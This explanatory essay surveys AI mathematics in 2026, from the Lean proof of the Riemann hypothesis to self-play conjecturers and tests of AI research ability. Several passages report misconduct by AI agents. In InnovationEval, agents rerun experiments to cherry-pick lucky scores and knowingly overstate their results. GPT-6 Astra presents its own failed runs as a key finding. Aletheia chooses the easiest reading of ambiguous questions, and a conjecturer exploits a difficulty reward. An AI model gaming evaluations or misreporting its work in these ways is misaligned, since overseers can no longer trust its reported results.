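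The rewrite also led to a second set of checks on the theorem. Rubinstein had already checked the original proof on computers at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 26 November he reported that the compact edition had passed a full comparator run, in which all six kernels accepted it after five hours. He could not use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland ran the same test with the sandbox and got the same result.

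### Turning the code into an explanation

Alpöge and Claude produced a version in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Jay estimates from the ratio of those pages to the original code that the compact edition would take fewer than 1,300 pages in ordinary language. The estimate is rough because dense code needs more explanation per line.

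Rubinstein has come closest to writing an account that number theorists can read. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, he wrote a 164-page draft within a day of the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The draft covers only the Riemann zeta function and works through the simplest case in full. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, but doesn't completely prove any of them. Readers can follow the structure of the proof, but still have to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

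Other mathematicians have begun to explain the proof in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

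## Can AI systems choose their own problems and make conjectures?

In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, people supplied both the question and the conjecture. Some AI systems write their own conjectures and prove them in Lean, but their developers mostly wanted practice problems for a prover, not new mathematics.

### Self-play in Lean

Expert iteration stalls once a prover has solved the statements within its reach. Dong and Ma (2025) get around this in *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover) by giving one language model two roles. In each round, the model writes new statements as conjecturer and tries to prove them as prover.

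1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, the proof, and a lemma that the proof uses. It writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture. It also makes 32 attempts at each statement it has not yet proved in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated into Lean.
3. Lean checks the proofs.
4. The software selects conjectures that were hard but provable, and the conjecturer trains on them.
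5. The prover trains on the accepted proofs, leaving out statements that it proved in half or more of its attempts.

In one example from the last round, the conjecturer started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. It wrote this:

```lean
theorem conjecture (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 1 → (1 + x)^(2*n) ≥ 1 + x^n := by sorry
```

If Lean accepts 5 of the 32 proofs, the pass rate is about 16%. STP keeps conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and no higher than 25%, so this one qualifies. A conjecture with no accepted proofs might be false, and one with nine (28%) would be too easy. An accepted proof must also use the lemma from step 1.

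The software then applies what Dong and Ma call an elegancy filter. It divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture, and discards the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratios. A 75-character conjecture with a 150-character proof has a ratio of 2, while a 400-character conjecture with a 100-character proof has a ratio of 0.25 and would probably be discarded. Finally, the software weights the remaining conjectures so that their topics resemble those of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists clustering on a few topics as one of STP's weaknesses.

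After 48 rounds and 3.6 million conjectures, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. That earlier result came from a different model, but Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from their own starting model with the same number of attempts per round, and it fell well behind STP. STP could not have reached 100%, because many of the statements are mistranslated or false. Of 20 unproved statements the researchers examined by hand, 13 were unprovable.

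A second experiment, in Isabelle, shows why the conjectures helped. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, so the prover had almost nothing to learn from. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a model that starts with no training and receives only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, in a formal language far simpler than Lean. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) explains that Minimo restricts what the model can write, so that every conjecture is well formed, and looks for proofs by tree search. Training favours conjectures that are hard for the current prover but that it can still prove, so the model has to find harder ones as the prover improves. Minimo also learns from failed searches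 by treating statements that a search did reach as if they had been its goal.

### Difficult but useless

Both systems score a conjecture mainly by how hard the current prover finds it. Neither considers whether anybody would want to know the answer.

Dong and Ma printed three of STP's conjectures, which they chose by hand to show their quality. The one above is true, but so is the stronger statement (1 + x)ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ, which also holds when x is greater than 1. Another is based on the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. It claims that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the theorem already shows that the remainder is 0. The third, which is more sensible, generalizes a formula for a geometric series by replacing a particular number with a variable.

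Longer training makes the problem worse. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 3,323 Lean problems for some 200 rounds. Their conjecturer sees a problem that the solver has failed on and writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is

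(1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score, between 0 and 1. The reward is 0 if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Suppose the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, so that 1 − s is 0.875. A clear and relevant problem with g = 0.8 earns 0.70, while an equally hard but convoluted one with g = 0.1 earns about 0.09.

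Without the Guide, the conjecturer learned to make problems harder by making them messier. Eventually, over 80% of its statements had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

In another run, the researchers removed the Guide and stopped showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems. The conjecturer still produced many problems that were hard for the solver, but training on them worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning without conjectures. This is good evidence that a reward for difficulty alone does not select useful problems, even when "useful" only means that they help the solver with other exercises. *GASP* identifies the same weakness in self-play for programming.

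The complete system did better than STP. Bailey and colleagues estimate that its solve rate would eventually level off 7% above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of this gain seems to come from showing the conjecturer a target, because the Guide raised the estimated limit only from 65.5% to 67.1%. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. They also tested a conjecturer that never trains, as in AlphaProof's method of generating variants of a given problem. The solver soon mastered every problem this conjecturer produced.

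People provided the direction in this experiment. They chose the 3,323 targets and wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws.

### Can a program recognise an interesting theorem?

Mathematicians also invent concepts, and a system that does the same needs some way to decide which ones to develop. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fermat, an environment for studying this choice. A program in Fermat starts with a few definitions and repeatedly applies rules to make new definitions or conjectures. For example, it can start with multiplication and define "x divides y" as "there is a z such that x times z is y". It can then define a function that counts a number's divisors, and define the primes as the numbers with exactly two. Fermat uses the automated prover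 Z3, rather than Lean, to try to settle the conjectures.

The number of possible definitions grows very quickly, and most are uninteresting. The researchers therefore had a language model write short programs that score how interesting each concept is, keep the best programs, and combine and improve them. These programs led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than scoring rules written by hand.

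However, a "discovery" here means reaching a concept on a list of well-known ones that the researchers had prepared. The experiment can show that a system reaches mathematics people already value, but the reward is 1 for a concept on the list and 0 for any other, even a valuable new one.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tests how well various measurements predict which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib. Contributors list some of these theorems as the main results of a file, others appear on lists such as "100 theorems", and some have names. Each figure below is the chance that a method ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield, so guessing would score 0.5.

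| Method | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All these features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

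STP's elegancy filter uses nearly the same ratio as the second row. That ratio predicts better than guessing but clearly worse than the full set of features, which includes the size of the statement, how many layers of earlier results the proof rests on, and how many subfields it draws on. Adding later use to these features did not improve the predictions, so a system would not need to wait for others to use a theorem before judging it.

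Mathematicians' preferences were also mostly shared. Gangloff fitted one common set of weights to all three kinds of choice. For main results, these weights scored 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to main results alone. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the common weights kept 91% (0.258/0.283) of the predictive power for main results. They kept 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. Fitting separate weights for each subfield did not improve the predictions, and it made them worse for main results.

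These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the task a research system would face. Every theorem in Mathlib was interesting enough for somebody to formalize, while a conjecturer has to pick a few good statements from millions that nobody has looked at. Many of the features also require a finished proof, so they can't help a system decide whether an open conjecture is worth months of effort. If developers used such a score as a training reward, the conjecturer might learn to exploit it, as it exploited the reward for difficulty.

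Other recent work generates conjectures without settling how to judge them. *LeanConjecturer* generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files and kept the 3,776 that were valid and non-trivial as training data. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes HypothesiX, an agent that proposes advanced conjectures and sometimes new definitions. Many of its conjectures are hard to check in Lean because Mathlib lacks the objects they concern. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) considers which candidate conjectures are worth formalizing, and why.

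### Google DeepMind's scale of autonomy

Claims that AI has done mathematics "autonomously" often leave out who chose the question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed a scale for such claims along with their results from Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that works in ordinary language. It has three levels of autonomy:

- H (primarily human): people produced the core mathematics, and AI made minor contributions.
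- C (collaboration): people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A (essentially autonomous): AI produced all the core mathematics without essential human help.

A separate scale rates the significance of the result from 0 to 4. The researchers classified their own results as follows.

| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
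| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable | Two papers to which AI added an improved proof or bound | Independence polynomials; a generalization of problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

The two empty rows are out of date, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a landmark. The more lasting issue is that a result can reach level A without being self-directed research in the sense used here. The paper on eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, has the highest rating in that column. Aletheia worked out all the mathematics, using methods from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had first studied these constants. But the constants came from those mathematicians' research, and a person asked Aletheia to calculate them for one family of groups, then a second, then a third. Feng and colleagues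 acknowledge that people posed the questions.

The paper on independence polynomials concerns ways to choose points in a network so that no two are neighbours. It got a lower autonomy rating, although Aletheia did more to set the direction. Aletheia suggested the overall strategy and several key lemmas, and the human authors worked out the details. In some places they kept only Aletheia's statements and found their own proofs.

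Other scales give more weight to the choice of question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels. At the second highest, a system comes up with subsidiary questions within a broad area that people have defined. It can identify important problems itself only at the highest level. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), even the most autonomous level starts with a human researcher's idea or question.

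When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia also tended to pick the reading that was easiest to answer. Of its 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems, 50 addressed something other than what Erdős had meant. This tendency would be a handicap in choosing problems, because a system free to choose its own question would have even more room to choose an easy one.

### Has a machine's question ever caught on?

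A search of arXiv papers posted since March 2026 found no documented case in which mathematicians took up a question that an AI system had chosen unprompted. The search did not cover news reports or older work, so such a case may well exist.

The closest example comes from Aletheia's work on Erdős problem 1051, which is about whether certain rapidly converging series have irrational sums. The original problem involves products of two neighbouring terms of a sequence, aₙaₙ₊₁. After Aletheia solved it, the mathematicians extended the result to products of any fixed number of neighbouring terms and asked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It suggested raising each term to its own power and gave a rough argument for why this should work. The mathematicians weakened one of the conditions, wrote a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the result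 was the best possible. The generalization became part of a research paper.

The model proposed a question that mathematicians considered worth answering, but they had already chosen the subject, solved an intermediate case and asked for a suggestion. This is closer to a good reply from a collaborator than to an independent choice of problem.

In most other documented work, a person chose the problem. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who tested Google's AI co-mathematician, gave it a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system tried to prove and disprove the statement in parallel, and that one of its reviewing agents found a flaw in the first proof. Lackenby saw how to fix the flaw and later generalized the result himself.

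Larger collections of AI results also include many problems that people posed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines results from OpenAI's October release, including results on many long-standing conjectures, such as Hadwiger's and Kaplansky's. It looks for new mathematical tools in the proofs, and the model may have invented useful concepts while working on other people's questions.

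Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, did better at proposing questions. It generated conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the number of points in the largest set in which no two are joined by a line. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. Graffiti was not a language model and could not prove its own conjectures, and Fajtlowicz chose the kinds of statement it looked for.

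## Does success at formal proof show the ability to do research?

Mathematics already has far more good open questions than anyone can answer, so a system that could answer them might count as a researcher even if it never posed any of its own. The argument that formal proof shows research ability therefore starts from what it takes to prove hard theorems.

A proof of a theorem that has resisted every known method has to contain a new idea. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Eight months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it by using chains of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's method for finite number systems, a connection few people would have expected. Long proofs also require planning. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem kept 29,511 linked statements in order for 11 days and dropped methods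 that weren't working. Lean also rejects fluent but empty arguments that may well impress a human reader.

The argument is good, but it doesn't settle whose ideas the proofs contain, whether the ability depends on having a checker, or whether an accepted proof is what mathematicians wanted.

### People chose the question and the approach

Alpöge decided to work on the Riemann hypothesis, picked the two ideas to combine and told Claude where to look for a similar pattern. A sceptic can say that making these choices was the research, and that Claude carried them out.

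But supervisors often give doctoral students a problem and a method to try, and universities still count the result as research. Alpöge didn't invent his question either. Riemann posed it in 1859, and nobody would fault a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis alone for using someone else's question. The approach doesn't always come from a person, either. In August Claude found its own way to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line, while a non-mathematician told it to keep going. OpenAI says almost all of its October results came from a single prompt.

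This reply is more convincing about the approach than about the question, because a supervisor expects a student to learn to choose problems eventually, and AI systems have yet to show that they can. However, AI companies have had little reason to find out, because a famous conjecture brings them more attention than a question nobody has heard of. According to Quanta Magazine, they seem particularly keen to resolve P versus NP, which carries a prize and has practical consequences for encryption. The shortage of questions chosen by AI is therefore better evidence of how companies use their models than of what the models could do.

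### Cheap checking makes search pay

Success in mathematics might depend on making many attempts and having Lean pick out the right ones, a kind of search that researchers in other fields can't use. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at a problem and 100 are right. Lean accepts those 100 and rejects the rest. A referee who recognises every right answer but catches only 99% of the wrong ones would accept the 100 right answers along with 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. In most sciences checking is also slow, and an attempt may need months in a laboratory.

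The recent records for elliptic curves are a good example of such a search, although they did not need Lean. The point x = 3, y = 5 lies on the elliptic curve y² = x³ − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines through known points gives infinitely many solutions, and they all come from the first one, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

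The record rank for an elliptic curve was at least 29. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that the last human advance took 18 years and that Claude has now found curves of rank 30 and 31. Claude needed only days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October, the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li regained the record with a curve of rank at least 32, whose equation has a coefficient of more than 100 digits. The rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold, according to TheHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's social media account that announced the curve.

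Finding such a curve is hard, but a computer can quickly confirm that the points lie on it and are independent. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes the searches that raised the record from 29 to 32 as AI-assisted and traces them to a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. So AI took a human technique further, and much faster than people had, but it didn't answer the bigger question of whether ranks have a limit.

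Search on this scale doesn't explain the best results, though. Before its August result, Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, none of which worked. That is very few compared with the number of arguments someone could write down, so Claude must have had some sense of which ideas were worth trying. The strongest systems also find their proofs in ordinary language and use Lean at the end, so they have to judge unfinished drafts without it.

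That judgement may still depend on answers being easy to check during training. If a model learned which ideas were promising from millions of problems with a definite right answer, it could be much worse at recognising promising ideas in a field without such problems, and only evidence from other fields can show whether it is.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Many mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and a correct proof may not help them do so. Avigad and colleagues write that "knowledge isn't worth having until it contributes to our understanding". Their example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. They have little doubt that the result is correct, but call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The Millennium Prize was meant to encourage exploration and understanding, and they report that mathematicians worried that focusing only on correctness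 would discourage both. They make a similar complaint about the October release, whose mathematics they find astonishing but whose write-ups they find mostly impenetrable.

An unreadable proof can still be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The November proof removes that condition, and people can rely on the test without reading the proof. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians had already found another fast test with no such condition in 2002. Human proofs can be hard to read too. The classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages, and nobody denies that it was research.

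A proof may also become readable later. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already far shorter than when Alpöge released it, and Rubinstein has begun to explain its structure. Avigad and colleagues themselves praise two AI results, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and Claude's August paper on the zeta function. They say both contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians built on them.

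In both of those cases, however, mathematicians helped explain the argument to their colleagues. The objection therefore counts somewhat against the claim that AI can carry out every stage of research, but much less against the claim that AI can discover mathematics, because a proof may contain the reasons a theorem is true before anyone has identified them.

### Tests on other kinds of research

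Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on tasks from its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

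In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded AI models' work against the standard they apply to people. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, both 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met only the easier requirements.

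The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The models' weaknesses on research tasks are the most relevant to this question. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and the experiment had no check that would reject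 this conclusion as Lean rejects an invalid proof.

Epoch's test is small and covers one organisation. It also leaves out some tasks AI can already do, because Epoch dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts most of the time.

OpenAI's figures come from its own researchers' daily work. In September, the company said in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. A November report with the same main title (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks assigned by researchers without human intervention.

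| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finished 35% of the longer tasks, compared with the 21% expected if each were two shorter tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success. Either agents can recover from mistakes, or researchers give them only the long tasks that suit them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

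Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

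The OpenAI and Epoch results are reasonably consistent with each other. Agents do best on tasks that a person has defined, and both tests begin with such a task.

### Looking for a new idea without Lean

InnovationEval, another Epoch project, comes closer to testing discovery. Agents had to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a method, from a recent paper the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

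After Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded gains the rules didn't allow, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The agents' working notes show that both recognised the problem and went ahead anyway, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Extra attempts at a noisy experiment can make a failure look like a success, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is valid however many attempts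 failed before it.

Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did not match its result, and neither did Fable 5 when it was allowed to read the paper. Models seem to have trouble both coming up with machine-learning ideas and carrying them out.

The same models are much stronger in mathematics. The table lists some of their mathematical results alongside their results on InnovationEval, Epoch's October test and two other tests. One is the Remote Labor Index, from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which measures how often an agent completes a freelance project to a standard that a paying client would accept. The other, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 476*, covers what pictures and videos imply but don't directly show, such as whether another book would fit on a shelf.

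| Model | Mathematics | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77 of 100 problems on FATE-X | No real improvement on InnovationEval; 15.8% of freelance projects |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All six problems from the 2026 IMO | At most 15% of the human improvement on InnovationEval |
| GPT-6 Astra | Seven of ten First Proof research problems | 65% on Epoch's tasks; 53.6% on visual reasoning, where people score 93.1% |

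These scores use different scales, so the size of the gaps means little. But a model that proves theorems at the level of doctoral exams can still fail at research in a neighbouring field. Some of the gaps are closing fast. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

In a larger experiment, described in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. They were good at checking, at least when they ran the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing the study. However, Maier found few new ideas in the results, and Times Higher Education's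 *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

Scientists reached a similar verdict on AI-generated ideas in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), where 6,749 researchers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated ideas that models had derived from the researchers' own papers. Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than older models, but no model suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist, which people do more freely. The raters favoured ideas that resembled their own, which made them imperfect judges of originality. AI graders agreed only weakly with the experts, but a small model trained on the ratings agreed with them much more and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. Some of what scientists call taste may therefore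 be learnable from enough examples.

There is also evidence of research ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also reports that it produced original academic research for Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, and calls that research interesting and useful. Theoretical physics is close to mathematics, so the physics results don't show that the ability extends far beyond mathematics. Mollick's request let the model decide more of the direction, but it is a single case.

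### Two readings of the Riemann result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters well beyond mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody could use that uranium directly in a bomb, but the same process might soon produce uranium that would work in one.

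Yudkowsky also responds to the suspicion that AI companies only solve problems that happen to be easy for AI. For three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Forecasters also expected the result later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s as recently as July, and still 2035 just before the announcement.

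Kai Williams, writing in Understanding AI, concludes more narrowly that the ability may not reach far beyond mathematics and code. How far the two readings differ depends largely on how much research counts as "anything you can definitely test". AI researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a score, but InnovationEval shows that this kind of test is much weaker than Lean. It is expensive and noisy, and agents can exploit it while appearing to make progress.

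However, AI is already speeding up AI development to some extent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR considers AI assistance the likely cause of most of this increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The increase is expected on Yudkowsky's reading, but it is also consistent with Williams's, because so much of AI development is writing code.

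Williams's reading fits the public models of late 2026 better. They are far ahead in mathematics, and their worst failures come when they have to interpret an experiment or decide what is worth reporting. His reading is a less reliable guide to 2027, because the forecasters who failed to predict the Riemann proof also had good reasons to expect slow progress. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand InnovationEval. If an agent matched a human method it had never seen, and the result did not depend on selecting lucky runs, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.
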